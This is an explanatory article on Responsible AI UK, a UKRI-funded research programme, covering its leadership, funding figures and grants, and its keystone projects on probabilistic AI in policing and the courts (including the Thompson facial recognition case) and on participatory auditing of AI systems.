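# Responsible AI UK: the UKRI national programme on trustworthy AI

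## How Responsible AI UK is organised and funded

Responsible AI UK (RAi UK) is a British research programme on how people design, use and govern artificial intelligence, and how it affects the people who live and work with it. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that distributes most government research funding, announced the programme in June 2023 with £31 million in funding. Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of AI at the University of Southampton, leads it with colleagues from universities in all four nations of the UK. The programme does some research itself and funds much more through grants, in fields that include health care, policing and education. It also funds training and advises government. Its members use "responsible AI" to mean AI whose makers and users attend to its effects on people and society as well as its technical performance.

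### Why UKRI created it

Before 2023, UKRI funded research on trustworthy AI through separate councils. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) funded the computing research, while other councils funded the social sciences and humanities. In its call for bids, *Responsible and trustworthy artificial intelligence*, UKRI described this approach as "piecemeal". It wanted a single leadership team to commission research, connect existing projects and speak to government on behalf of the field.

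UKRI argued that lawyers and social scientists need to be involved while engineers are still designing a system, because developers cannot simply correct a bias once businesses and the public have adopted it. UKRI listed technical gaps, such as reliability and security, alongside human ones, such as whether the people a system affects can understand what it does. For example, a hospital tool could predict accurately but give doctors no idea when to doubt it.

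UKRI also had an economic motive. It asked bidders to deliver outcomes that included wider adoption of AI and greater public "trust and acceptance". Those goals are in slight tension with a programme meant to find out whether particular systems deserve trust, since good research may well conclude that a police force or a hospital should not use one.

The announcement came during London Tech Week, as part of a package described in UKRI's *£54m to develop secure AI that can help solve major challenges*. Chloe Smith, then the science secretary, presented the investment as complementing the government's planned summit on AI safety and its Foundation Model Taskforce.

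Several members of Ramchurn's team had previously run the UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems (TAS) Hub, which studied trust in machines that act with some independence from people, such as drones and robots. The Hub received £14,069,722 and was at the centre of a wider £33 million TAS programme, according to *Selected projects*, a list kept by Schneiders, a researcher who worked on both programmes. Southampton, the University of Nottingham and King's College London ran the Hub. Ramchurn was its director, and its research director, Joel Fischer of Nottingham, became RAi UK's first head of research.

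The Hub also handed over work in progress. In April 2023, a month before RAi UK began, it commissioned a set of small projects so that the new programme would start with research already under way, according to RAi UK's first annual report, *Vision to Reality* (2024). One team built a robot that nods and blinks as it listens, to test whether such behaviour leads people to trust it too much or tell it too much. Another studied whether members of the public would act on legal advice from a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI that produces text and answers questions. The second project shows how the subject had widened from machines that move about to all kinds of AI.

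### Who decides what

Ramchurn is chief executive. His deputy is Gina Neff of the University of Cambridge, who studies the social effects of technology, and Matt Jones of Swansea University is chief operating officer. An executive management team, which Tom Rodden of Nottingham chairs, sets the strategy and balances the work of five departments, which RAi UK calls "pillars":

- Research and Innovation runs the main funding calls and oversees the projects. Bashar Nuseibeh of the Open University took over as its chair in July 2025.
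- Skills, under Muffy Calder of the University of Glasgow, pays for courses and teaching materials.
- Public Engagement, Outreach and Policy is the responsibility of Sana Khareghani of King's, who once headed the government's Office for AI.
- Equities, under Elvira Perez Vallejos of Nottingham, watches over inclusion, including who sits on the panels that award grants.
- Ecosystem Coordination keeps up links with other research programmes.

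Besides the universities already named, King's College London's *Responsible AI UK* lists University College London and Queen's University Belfast as consortium members. The core funding is spread among the members, and King's put its own share at £5 million, about a sixth of the original total.

Two groups advise the leaders. An Industry Advisory Board comments on whether the research is useful outside universities. An Ambassadors Council, led by the Southampton computer scientist Wendy Hall, links the programme to organisations abroad. It first met in October 2025, with members from China, Australia, the United States and India. The council offers little scrutiny because Hall also belongs to the leadership team. In its call, UKRI separately required an independent board to provide scrutiny, meeting at least every six months, with members from outside the host universities and a seat for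 UKRI's own appointee.

UKRI also scheduled a review of the whole grant for the second year and kept some discretion over how much to pay in each of the last three. In the first two years, RAi UK could spend across all of UKRI's subjects, but UKRI intended the funding for the final three years mainly for research within EPSRC's remit of engineering and the physical sciences. RAi UK held its largest competitions in the first year, while the wider remit still applied.

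### £31 million or £35 million, four years or five

Published accounts of the budget disagree, mostly because of how British research councils fund universities. A council normally pays 80% of a project's "full economic cost", which includes overheads such as buildings and administration, and the university pays the rest. UKRI advertised a single award of up to £25 million on these terms, which is 80% of £31.25 million. The University of Cambridge's *Responsible and trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2023), a notice of the same call, gives the total budget as £31.2 million. The often-quoted £31 million is therefore very probably the full cost of the work, with UKRI's own contribution closer to £25 million.

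In May 2024, UKRI committed a further £4 million, announced in *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances*, and RAi UK has since described itself as a £35 million investment. That total matches the original £31 million plus the new £4 million, but the first may be a full-cost figure and the second a cash payment. If so, UKRI's actual spending is closer to £29 million. Schneiders gives a third figure, £26,768,601, without saying what it covers.

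UKRI's call set the programme to run from 1 May 2023 to 31 March 2028 and ruled out extensions except in exceptional circumstances. That is four years and eleven months, which King's rounds to five years. UKRI wrote of "four years" in May 2024, when slightly less than four remained. In late 2026, RAi UK's website advertised a members' meeting for January 2027 and an awards event for March 2027.

For scale, UKRI valued its whole portfolio of AI investments at £1 billion in 2024. RAi UK accounts for about 3% of that.

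### How the money reaches projects

UKRI suggested that bidders divide the grant roughly into thirds: one for the leadership team and its own research, one for further research led by the consortium, and one for competitions open to others. Before the largest competition, RAi UK held 22 roundtables and four public meetings, in London, Belfast, Glasgow and Cardiff. It drew three themes from them: AI in organisations and the economy, harms and benefits, and law and regulation. RAi UK received more than 370 applications across the first year's schemes and funded 23 projects from four streams.

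EPSRC pays Southampton, which pays the grant holder, so a winning university does not deal with UKRI directly. RAi UK's *Terms and Conditions* (2025), written for its collaboration grants, pass risk down to the grant holder. The grant holder covers 20% of the cost and receives the other 80% only after finishing the project and submitting an invoice, an account of spending and a report signed by every partner. Southampton owes nothing unless EPSRC has paid it first. Both may audit the grant holder's accounts. Grant holders may not buy equipment with the money, and they must let Southampton use the results for non-commercial research and teaching. These conditions are ordinary for a university, but a small charity might find it hard to wait until the end for payment.

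The awards differ enormously in size. The averages below are simple divisions of the published totals, so individual grants will vary.

| Type of grant | Awards | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keystone | 3 | £10.5 million | £3.5 million |
| Satellite | 2 | £1.4 million | £700,000 |
| Impact Accelerator | 7 | £1.8 million | about £260,000 |
| Enterprise fellowship | 3 | over £300,000 | over £100,000 |
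| Collaboration | 11 | close to £200,000 | about £18,000 |

**Keystone projects** are the programme's main investment in new research. RAi UK's *Keystone Projects* (2023), the guidance for applicants, set a funding range of £2 million to £3.5 million, and all three winners received the maximum or close to it. PROBabLE Futures studies uncertain AI results in policing and the courts, PHAWM develops ways for ordinary users to audit AI, and AdSoLve tests language models for medicine and law. Applicants had only 15 days from the full announcement to express an interest, which must have favoured groups that already knew each other.

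**Satellite projects** are attached to RAi UK but are funded from the extra money UKRI committed in 2024. The Productivity Institute, an economics research body, received £650,000 to study what encourages firms to use AI responsibly and what discourages them. Diane Coyle leads the work, which includes an open database of AI use across the British economy. The other satellite, Public Voices in AI, received £750,000.

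**Impact Accelerator** grants turn existing research into something people can use. The seven grants total £1.8 million, according to East Midlands Business Link's *Nottingham academics receive funding to help make AI safe to use*. One of the funded projects, AI Accountability for Policing and Security (AIPAS), began from the complaint that accountability is too abstract for a police force to act on. RAi UK asked the team for practical mechanisms and a software tool. Babak Akhgar's group at Sheffield Hallam University consulted police specialists and the public, settled on 12 principles, and turned them into step-by-step guidance and an assessment tool. By late 2025 five police forces were reviewing the guidance, according to RAi UK's *Annual Report 2025*. In another project, Amplify, Simon Robinson's team at Swansea and partners in India extended a speech-recognition toolkit for languages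 with few recordings to train on, so that speakers without technical training could help build the systems.

**International partnerships** link British researchers with a centre abroad. RAi UK received 78 proposals and chose 11, which began in February 2024. In Understanding Robot Autonomy in Public, the University of Nottingham and Sweden's national road and transport research institute observed how passers-by deal with delivery robots in Britain and driverless shuttles in Sweden. The researchers worked in ordinary streets because laboratory studies miss people who encounter robots without choosing to.

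**Cornerstone projects** belong to RAi UK's own postdoctoral researchers. Some grew out of a "sandpit" in June 2024, an intensive workshop in which 27 researchers formed teams and designed projects. In one of these projects, ART-I, Liz Dowthwaite of Nottingham gathered artists' views on AI and used them to plan new artworks and an exhibition. Its survey drew 36 responses, which is enough to suggest themes but too few to measure opinion. The early-career researchers also began a review of the sandpit format after complaints that such events exclude some people.

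**Collaboration grants** are the smallest and support short joint projects. RAi UK (2026) announced 11 of them on 26 January 2026, covering the sustainability of AI, its costs and benefits in use, skills, and engineering. A team at the University of Warwick is working with two NHS trusts to evaluate voice technology that helps clinicians with their notes, and Miriam Fernandez at the Open University is studying AI's effect on the gender pay gap. The standard terms required such projects to finish by 31 March 2026 unless Southampton agreed another date. On that timetable, £18,000 is enough for a workshop, a pilot or a few weeks of someone's time.

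### Training, start-ups and a meeting place

The skills programme began with a survey of existing training. Researchers at RAi UK found 250 resources through Google searches and noticed that many courses advertised as "responsible AI" taught only technical topics. School teachers and health workers had little to choose from. Six skills projects followed in September 2024.

Francine Ryan's team at the Open University produced eight free online courses on AI and the law, with help from law firms and the charity Citizens Advice. The courses are for lawyers and for people who represent themselves in court. People without a lawyer may have nobody to warn them when a chatbot gets the law wrong. RAi UK reports more than 56,000 course views, which suggests demand but doesn't show how many people finished a course. In another project, Judy Robertson's group at the University of Edinburgh worked with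 teachers on a handbook of AI lessons, and a copy went to every secondary school in Scotland in August 2025.

Enterprise fellowships help academics turn research into a business over 12 to 18 months. The total in the table comes from RAi UK's *Responsible Ai UK Awards over £300,000 to Enterprise Fellows*. Zoe Kourtzi is developing a tool that predicts dementia early, Lars Kunze is developing a service that analyses "black box" recordings from autonomous machines, and David Elizondo is developing a system to reduce waste in banana processing. The goal of a larger start-up scheme is to involve 300 researchers in hackathons and finish with seven funded companies.

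In September 2025, RAi UK and two other UKRI research hubs held the first UK AI Research Symposium (UKAIRS) at Northumbria University. The 340 participants came from 59 institutions and presented more than 50 papers. Only 8% came from industry, so this was largely an academic meeting. RAi UK scheduled the second symposium for 24 November 2026.

Responsible AI UK has recruited more than 60 NHS staff as "AI champions" to promote careful use of AI among their colleagues. It has also run a joint sandpit with the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and formed a partnership with the European Trustworthy AI Association, whose founders include the manufacturers Thales and Safran.

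### Its neighbours

Three other British bodies work on similar questions and are often mentioned alongside RAi UK. Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID) is a programme that brings the arts and humanities into responsible AI. The Alan Turing Institute is the national institute for data science and AI, and its work covers far more than responsible AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute is an independent research body set up by the Nuffield Foundation, a charity, to study how data and AI affect society.

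RAi UK differs from all three because its job is to fund and connect research across disciplines. UKRI told bidders to work closely with the Turing and Ada Lovelace institutes but to keep the programme's governance separate from both. Both institutes still share in the Public Voices in AI grant. The original summary of RAi UK, which the University of Southampton still publishes, describes a wider aim of coordinating the UK's AI research networks and programmes, working with both institutes among others.

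### What the programme counts as impact

RAi UK expects research to change practice mainly through things that other people can use, such as a toolkit, a course, a technical standard or evidence for a parliamentary committee. Most project teams therefore include an outside partner from the start. The clearest success may be AEGIS, an Impact Accelerator project on AI that interprets or imitates human emotion. Andrew McStay's team at Bangor University contributed to a standard on "emulated empathy" that the IEEE, an international engineering association, published in 2024. The standard needed approval from outside the programme, but companies may not follow it.

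Two other examples are real uses of research, but they are weaker evidence of influence than they first appear, because a project's partners are easier to persuade than outsiders. RAi UK cites a policy document by the Swedish transport institute as evidence that the study of robots in public had influenced policy, but the institute was a partner in that project. The Open University has adopted an AI tutoring system, but its own researchers led the work on it.

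The programme-wide totals come from Researchfish, an online system in which grant holders record what their work has produced. By August 2025 they had entered 157 publications, 103 collaborations, 432 engagement activities, 36 influences on policy and £1.9 million of further funding. These figures show that the researchers have been active and that others have invited them to take part, but not what resulted. RAi UK's account of its policy work includes answers to public consultations, which anyone may submit, as well as oral evidence to Parliament, which requires an invitation. The total of 36 policy influences does not show the mix of such activities, or how often an official changed a decision as a result.

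Elsewhere in the same annual report, RAi UK estimates that it has secured "at least £3 million" in follow-on money from "other research grants and activities". Both this figure and the £1.9 million can be true, because the estimate may include money that nobody had yet entered in Researchfish. The £1.9 million is the safer number because it is based on individual entries. Winning another grant mostly shows that a funder liked the proposal, and even £3 million is less than the cost of one keystone project.

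The programme or its grant holders reported all of these results. UKRI planned one outside check, a review in the second year, but designed it to settle the grant's scope and the plans for the last three years. Finding out whether police forces, hospitals or schools now use AI better would require comparing those that adopted RAi UK's tools with those that did not.

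## Uncertain AI results in policing and the courts: PROBabLE Futures

PROBabLE Futures, one of RAi UK's three keystone projects, is a four-year research project on what happens when police officers, lawyers and juries rely on AI output that is only probably right. Marion Oswald, a law professor at Northumbria University, leads it. The team uses "probabilistic AI" to mean tools whose output is a likelihood or a best guess. Facial recognition is one example, because the software reports only that a passer-by resembles someone on a list. The team also studies programs that predict reoffending or crime hot spots, and LLMs that summarise statements.

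Northumbria University's *Major funding for flagship research project on AI in Law Enforcement* (2024) puts the grant at £3.4 million, the funder's 80% share. The university has since called it a £4.2 million project, and that figure is very probably the full cost of the same work. Northumbria shares the research with the universities of Glasgow, Northampton, Leicester, Newcastle and Cambridge. The outside partners listed in Northumbria University's *PROBabLE Futures* include the National Police Chiefs' Council, the Home Office, Microsoft and the legal charity JUSTICE. Some of these partners use or sell the kind of AI the team assesses, which helps with access but makes the project's independence harder to show.

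### How uncertainty drops out of a case file

The project's central argument is that the uncertainty in an AI tool's result can be lost once people act on it. The result may be wrong, but an officer has to do something definite, such as stop a person or let them pass. The officer's written account of what happened may not record how uncertain the result was, so people who read it later, including at a trial, may treat the result as fact.

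Taka, Sevegnani and colleagues (2025) warn in *Mapping the Probabilistic AI Ecosystem in Criminal Justice in England and Wales* that the problem can grow when one AI system uses another's output. For example, one tool may transcribe an interview and another summarise the transcript, so that a wrongly transcribed word reappears in a fluent summary. Uncertainty is especially hard to see in LLM output because the models calculate probabilities for the next word, but the reader sees only finished sentences.

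Even an accurate tool can mislead a careful officer if the people it is meant to find are rare. In an invented example, a camera scans 10,000 people, 5 of whom are on a police watchlist. The software detects people on the watchlist 90% of the time and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

- Correct alerts: 5 × 0.9 = 4.5
- False alerts: 9,995 × 0.001 ≈ 10
- Share of alerts that are correct: 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 10) ≈ 31%

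More than two alerts in three therefore point to the wrong person, although the software ignores 99.9% of the people who are not on the list. If 50 wanted people had walked past instead of 5, about 82% of the alerts would have been right. An officer who knows only the software's error rates cannot tell how far to trust an alert. The similarity score does not help much either. It measures how alike two images are, so a score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that they show the same person.

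Suppose one of the ten false alerts leads an officer to stop and search a man, and the officer finds a knife. The officer writes in a statement that facial recognition "identified" the man, and an LLM shortens this for the prosecutor to "police identified the suspect". To argue at trial that the officer had no reasonable grounds for the stop, the defence needs the similarity score, the threshold for an alert and the number of false alerts that day. If nobody kept those records, the court hears only that the police identified him.

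An officer can often clear up a false alert by checking someone's identity, so most of the ten people would suffer only an unwanted stop. But the risk in court has a rough precedent. In *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to the Call for Evidence*, Jorgensen, Paul and Oswald (2025) point to the Post Office scandal, in which defendants had to show that the Horizon accounting software was unreliable. Horizon was ordinary software, and defendants may find it even harder to challenge a tool whose supplier cannot fully explain a particular result.

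### The Thompson case

In February 2024, police stopped Shaun Thompson outside London Bridge station and told him he was a "wanted man". He was returning from a shift with a group that tries to keep teenagers away from knife crime (Ball, 2026, *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute*). The Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition had mistaken him for his brother, who was on a watchlist, according to *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*, a note by the law firm CMS. The calculation above treats every passer-by as equally likely to cause a false alert, but a close relative of a wanted person probably faces a much higher risk.

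Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's policy in the High Court, arguing that it left officers too much discretion (*The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police*, 2026). Two judges rejected the claim on 21 April 2026. They found that the policy, which the force adopted in September 2024, was clear enough about whom officers could look for, when and where. The Court of Appeal had earlier ruled against South Wales Police because its rules lacked that detail.

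*Just saying…5 things the High Court in the Thompson case thinks*, the project's commentary by Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues, concentrates on what the judges did not decide. Thompson's lawyers barely argued that the system discriminated by race. They also accepted the 2023 National Physical Laboratory evaluation that the police rely on. The evaluation found no statistically significant difference between races or genders at a match threshold of 0.6, although lower thresholds introduced racial bias. Oswald and colleagues reply that a difference can be unfair without being statistically significant, and that the laboratory's test conditions may not match conditions on a street.

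They also question how well the tactic works. The Equality and Human Rights Commission told the court that positive identifications averaged 0.06% of the number of people on the watchlist. The Met's recent lists held 10,000 to 17,000 names, so that average would mean roughly 6 to 10 identifications per deployment. Wanted people are evidently rare among those who pass the cameras, as in the invented example. The police routinely delete each watchlist after an operation, so nobody can check later whom the cameras missed or work out the true equivalent of the example's 90% detection rate.

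The judges noticed that some watchlists for different places were exactly the same size. They accepted that this was hard to explain as coincidence and that the Met might have used one list twice, which would bear on whether it was following its own policy. They reached no conclusion on this because the claim concerned only the policy's wording. They also did not rule on Thompson's stop, which took place under an older policy. The Met paid him an undisclosed settlement.

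Oswald and colleagues suggest that the judges were "perhaps" hinting that somebody should bring these issues to court. That reads a lot into the judgment, since a judge can note that nobody argued a point without endorsing it. In the project's earlier evidence to Parliament, Jorgensen and colleagues wrote of an "absence of legal checks" on the technology. The ruling weakens that claim, because the court found that the Met's policy set legally adequate limits. But the police wrote those limits themselves, and no independent body with enforcement powers monitors how officers apply them. The commentary calls for a regulator to do so. The Home Office had already begun consulting on a new legal framework in December 2025, and Oswald, McCartney and colleagues responded for the project in *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use* (2026).

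### The police case

Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, called the judgment an "important victory for public safety". In June 2026 he argued that forces should not have to wait for new legislation before using each new technology. In *Police use of AI*, written for the civil liberties group Liberty, Cardoso (2026) agrees that a separate law for every tool would be impractical, but objects that police have introduced many systems without any oversight.

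Police also say AI saves them time. In one kidnapping case, software helped them review 800 hours of footage in three hours, and the suspect pleaded guilty early, according to Police Professional's *Safeguards can't keep up with AI in policing*. The saving is real if the software found the relevant clips, but the example does not show what it missed, which could include footage that would help a defendant. A guilty plea also means the prosecution does not have to defend the method at trial.

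The project accepts much of this case. Its *Consultation Response to Sir Brian Leveson's Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2025) recognises potential benefits but warns against treating speed as the main measure of success. PROBabLE Futures reports that participants at one of its workshops agreed that such tools work best for triage, in which software finds material for a person to examine and judge. They compared the tools to police dogs. Video search suits triage well because an officer can watch the clip. A prediction that someone will reoffend is harder to use in this way because nobody can check it at the time.

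The sharpest disagreement is over expansion. In August 2025 the Home Office announced ten more facial recognition vans for seven forces, to catch people wanted for serious offences. Jorgensen and colleagues object that nobody had published a cost-benefit study or a comparison with less intrusive policing. The objection is fair, because arrest numbers from a deployment do not show how many people the same officers would have found by other means.

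### Finding out what police already use

Police forces often adopt AI separately, so there was no complete list of the tools in use. Taka and colleagues set out to build one for England and Wales. They divided criminal justice into eight stages, from community policing to probation, and recorded where each tool operates, who made it and whether it is experimental, on trial or deployed. They also sorted the tools by function. Some analyse material, for instance by matching a face, while others combine data to make a prediction or generate new text.

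The researchers used public sources and checked them through interviews. For the interim report they interviewed 16 people, including nine officers from seven of the 43 territorial forces in England and Wales. Some of the people they approached refused or withdrew. The researchers found that forces rely heavily on private suppliers, which matters in court because a force may not be able to explain software it bought.

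The finished map, announced in Northumbria University's *AI in policing* (2026), contains 70 tools, of which 27 are live and about 34 are in trials or pilots. The university concludes that police are adopting AI faster than the rules can keep up. Cardoso describes the map as showing more than 70 tools "in use", which overstates the number in full operation. The total is probably higher than 70, though, because the researchers could count only what forces had published or were willing to discuss. The map does not show how often officers use each tool or how well it works.

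The project has written a Responsible AI Checklist for Policing to help forces decide whether to adopt a tool. It covers scientific, operational and legal questions, and is separate from the guidance produced by AIPAS, the RAi UK project on police accountability. Jorgensen and colleagues acknowledge the checklist's main weakness, which is that no force has to use it.

Testing LLMs is harder, because one model can do many jobs and its errors vary with the job. A model that summarises news articles well may still omit legally important details from a witness statement. *Don't Let AI Do the Policing* (Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop on this problem that PROBabLE Futures, the National Police Chiefs' Council and the Home Office held in November 2025. Over a day and a half, participants discussed what a police evaluation should include and tried out real systems in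 a hackathon. Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues explain that the need is growing because the Home Office is setting up a National Centre for AI in Policing as part of a major expansion.

### Explaining AI to a jury

To study the courtroom stage, the project designed two mock jury trials that include AI evidence. In 2026 it first asked specialists in policing, AI, law, psychology and linguistics to criticise its scenarios at a "World Café", a group discussion format. PROBabLE Futures reports that participants most often remarked that the AI is rarely the real problem, although the team had expected questions about algorithms. The problem may be how police gathered the evidence or what they disclosed, and a jury that concentrates on the unfamiliar software could overlook a weak investigation.

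The participants were more comfortable with automatic transcription by AI, because anyone can compare the text with the recording. They had more doubts about AI software that looks for an object from a witness's description, because any error by the witness carries over into the search. They also thought jurors might invent explanations for gaps in the evidence, such as missing camera footage.

Their most practical advice was for police forces to have a clear policy and keep a record of testing and verification before any case reaches court. In the example of the man with the knife, the defence could then examine that record. The officers who operate these tools often just press a button and receive a result, so courts will need other witnesses to explain the record and how the software works.

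Several participants thought a tool's credibility would depend on whether a jury could understand it. If they are right, jurors may trust a poor tool too much when it comes with a simple explanation. But these are specialists' predictions about jurors, and the project does not report how many specialists took part. The mock trials should provide better evidence. The team scheduled them for late 2026 and early 2027 and has announced that it held the first. Two trials can show where jurors and lawyers get confused but are too few to measure how AI evidence affects verdicts.

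### An inquiry in Parliament

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights opened an inquiry into AI in July 2025. PROBabLE Futures and RAi UK made separate submissions that September.

For the project, Jorgensen and colleagues focused on law enforcement. They asked for a statutory framework, independent oversight and continual testing under working conditions. They also wanted the law to require companies that sell AI to public bodies to explain how it works to the buyer and to people who challenge a decision. They pointed out that nobody had settled what safeguards should apply when an LLM drafts a witness statement that later becomes evidence.

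RAi UK's submission in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, by Kiden, Yazdanpanah and colleagues, criticised a government plan to estimate asylum seekers' ages from their faces, but did not discuss policing. The researchers warned that trauma and malnutrition can make a child look older, so the software might class that child as an adult. They wanted liability law to cover every stage of a system's life and to trace each harm to its cause, such as a developer's update or a user's settings. They also noted that the government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, concentrates on misuse and does not deal with bias.

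Sarah Kiden of the University of Southampton gave oral evidence for RAi UK to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 29 October 2025. According to the uncorrected transcript, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), she doubted that existing regulators have the skills to oversee AI and suggested that public bodies should refuse to buy tools from developers who do not meet their conditions. She also quoted another academic's view that it is sometimes "good to be second", so Britain might not need to rush, but she thought that deaths linked to chatbots might call for regulation.

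The Joint Committee on Human Rights called for immediate action in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 recommendations in the report, including a ban on AI that infers people's emotions. The committee's main proposals overlap with both submissions, but more closely with the one from PROBabLE Futures.

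| Issue | PROBabLE Futures | RAi UK | Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| New law | A statutory framework for AI in law enforcement | Frameworks for particular sectors, such as health care | A dedicated AI Bill |
| Oversight | Independent oversight of high-stakes uses | Criticised the lack of an outside oversight body | A new AI regulator |
| Developers | A duty on public suppliers to be transparent | Liability at every stage, from design to maintenance | Duties on developers as well as users |
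| Bans | Police systems that have not had a human rights evaluation | None proposed; caution over age checks | The most dangerous uses |

This overlap is weak evidence of influence. The committee received more than 70 written submissions and held ten oral sessions, and its summary names none of them. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, who appeared alongside Kiden, also wanted better-resourced regulators and obligations on developers. The summary does not mention AI-generated evidence in criminal trials, the project's most distinctive concern. The committee was pursuing facial recognition separately, and its chair wrote to the Home Secretary about bias and the technology's use on children, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026) records.

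The government's reply was due by 14 November 2026 but had not appeared by 1 December. That day, campaigners published the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) to press the prime minister for an AI Bill. The signatories include Silkie Carlo and Gina Neff, RAi UK's deputy chief executive, who signed as head of a research centre at Cambridge.

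## Auditing AI with the people it affects, and testing language models: PHAWM and AdSoLve

The other two keystone projects study how to check an AI system before people rely on it. Participatory Harm Auditing Workbenches and Methodologies (PHAWM) develops audits that people without AI training can carry out. AdSoLve, short for Addressing Socio-technical Limitations of LLMs for Medical and Social Computing, develops tests for language models in medicine and law.

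Simone Stumpf, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, leads PHAWM. It has £3.5 million in funding and runs for 47 months from May 2024, until RAi UK ends. Seven universities are doing the research with 28 partners, including Microsoft, Nokia and the Ada Lovelace Institute. The team is trying out participatory audits, in which the people who use an AI system, or are affected by its decisions, help choose the standards and judge the results. In a conventional audit, specialists compare the system with standards set by experts. The University of Glasgow's *UofG lends support to UK projects* (2024) lists four areas for this work: health, online media, cultural heritage, and Wikipedia articles written with AI.

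### Auditing a hospital-risk score

The health work began with Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission (SPARRA), which NHS Scotland uses to predict how likely a patient is to need emergency hospital care within a year. A high score can prompt a doctor to offer help early, so a patient whose score is too low may not get that help.

*Ensuring Artificial Intelligence is Safe and Trustworthy* (Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) describes three workshops on SPARRA in late 2024. The researchers chose 12 people aged 20 to 74 from 96 volunteers, giving priority to under-represented and marginalised groups, and paid them £40 a session. Ten returned for the second workshop and nine for the third.

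At the first workshop, the researchers introduced auditing and SPARRA. The participants discussed when an audit should happen, who should carry it out and what auditors would need to know. They then filled in a grid showing whom the scores would affect, and whether for better or worse. The researchers condensed the negative entries into seven possible harms.

At the second, participants rated each harm for likelihood and impact. Most ratings were close together, but the harm that clearly came first was that patients with "low resource access" might receive inaccurate scores and so a late diagnosis. Participants assumed that the system holds too little data on such patients to score them properly. The researchers explained how SPARRA's developers measure performance and fairness, then asked participants to devise their own measures.

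One proposal was to compare the average score of patients with low resource access with the average for everyone else. This is easy to understand, but it could miss the harm the participants feared. Suppose 20% of the poorer patients and 10% of the others will need emergency care. If SPARRA gives both groups an average risk of 10%, it passes the test while understating the poorer patients' risk by half. A better test would compare each group's average score with the share of its members who later went to hospital. Either test needs a way to tell the groups apart. The participants suggested income or employment status, but SPARRA's data include neither.

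At the third workshop, participants sketched the screens of an auditing tool. They asked for worked examples of measures and a way to set the pass threshold. The workshops produced a plan for an audit but no assessment of SPARRA.

RAi UK gives a total of 17 participants for the health work, which includes a second tool, the School Attachment Monitor. This prototype analyses the speech of children aged 5 to 9 to help psychologists understand their bond with a caregiver. Di Campli San Vito, Fringi and colleagues (2026) report the combined results in *Empowering Stakeholders with Participatory Auditing of Predictive AI*. Participants named some effects that existing lists of AI harms leave out, but they needed help to measure them. In the University of Glasgow's *New research could empower non-experts to help create trustworthy AI applications* (2026), Eva Fringi said that they responded well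 to step-by-step prompts and examples of earlier measures. That help is essential because, even when participants choose the right concern, a poor measure can let a tool pass an audit it should fail.

### "Event" instead of "harm"

PHAWM's method now uses the word "event" instead of "harm", though "harm" remains in the project's name. RAi UK says that participants in both the health and the heritage workshops preferred "event" because it covers good outcomes as well as risks. In *Creating an Effective Methodology for End-User Engagement in AI Auditing*, O'Hara, Fringi and Simpson (2025) give another reason, that "harm" is too subjective. They define an event as something an AI application triggers that may affect someone or something. Auditors rate how likely an event is and how large its effect would be, and judge whether that effect is good or bad.

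With SPARRA, an early offer of help and a missed diagnosis both count as events, so auditors can weigh one against the other. But they still have to decide what counts as bad, and the neutral word "event" makes that judgement less visible.

The heritage work involved more people, with 96 professionals taking part in six workshops and two evaluation sessions. They discussed how they work now and developed realistic scenarios for auditing AI that describes and summarises historical collections. Librarians and curators know their material, so they may spot a wrong description more easily than a patient can spot a wrong risk score. PHAWM has deposited anonymous transcripts of two heritage workshops from August 2025, so other researchers can check how the team interpreted them.

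### The workbench

The team turned these ideas into a piece of software, the PHAWM workbench. RAi UK dates Version 1, with openly available code, to October 2025. The public launch came on 18 February 2026, with the University of Glasgow's *Research project launches free tool to make AI safer and more trustworthy* (2026). An audit has four stages:

1. The organisation that starts the audit, called the instigator, describes the AI system in plain language.
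2. The instigator invites people who use the system and people whom its decisions affect.
3. The participants identify possible good and bad effects, choose ways to measure them and set their own criteria. The system passes or fails on each participant's criteria.
4. The instigator collects the results and draws up a plan of action.

In an audit of SPARRA, the instigator might be a health board and the participants patients and family doctors. A patient could fail the system because it underestimates poorer people's risk, while a doctor could pass it because it finds most of the people who need help. The software records the disagreement, and the health board has to decide what to do about it. Participants in the health workshops had found pass and fail too restrictive and asked for a third option for effects that fit neither. The university's description of the released tool mentions only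 pass and fail.

The instigator writes the description that participants rely on, chooses whom to invite and decides whether anything changes. That much control suits a hospital that wants to improve its own system, but it makes the audit a weak way to hold a reluctant organisation to account. Di Campli San Vito, Stumpf and colleagues adopt a definition of auditing that requires independence, and the SPARRA participants mostly proposed outside auditors.

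### Do lay auditors find problems that experts miss?

PHAWM's most informative test so far concerns search engines. For *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) ran three workshops with 21 people in November and December 2025. They recruited through posters and mailing lists at their university, and many participants were students or researchers.

The participants searched a copy of Wikipedia with two ranking methods. BM25 matches keywords, while MonoT5 uses a neural network to estimate how well each page fits the meaning of a query. For the query "famous doctor", the researchers scored both methods on a standard scale from 0 to 1, which gives higher scores when relevant pages appear near the top. BM25 scored 0.09 and MonoT5 scored 1, although only one researcher judged which pages were relevant.

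The participants noticed that MonoT5's results were skewed towards European men, which the perfect score did not show. One note read "All dead? All men?" They also wanted to know where the articles came from, and they connected biased results to stereotypes, political polarisation and the power of a few technology companies.

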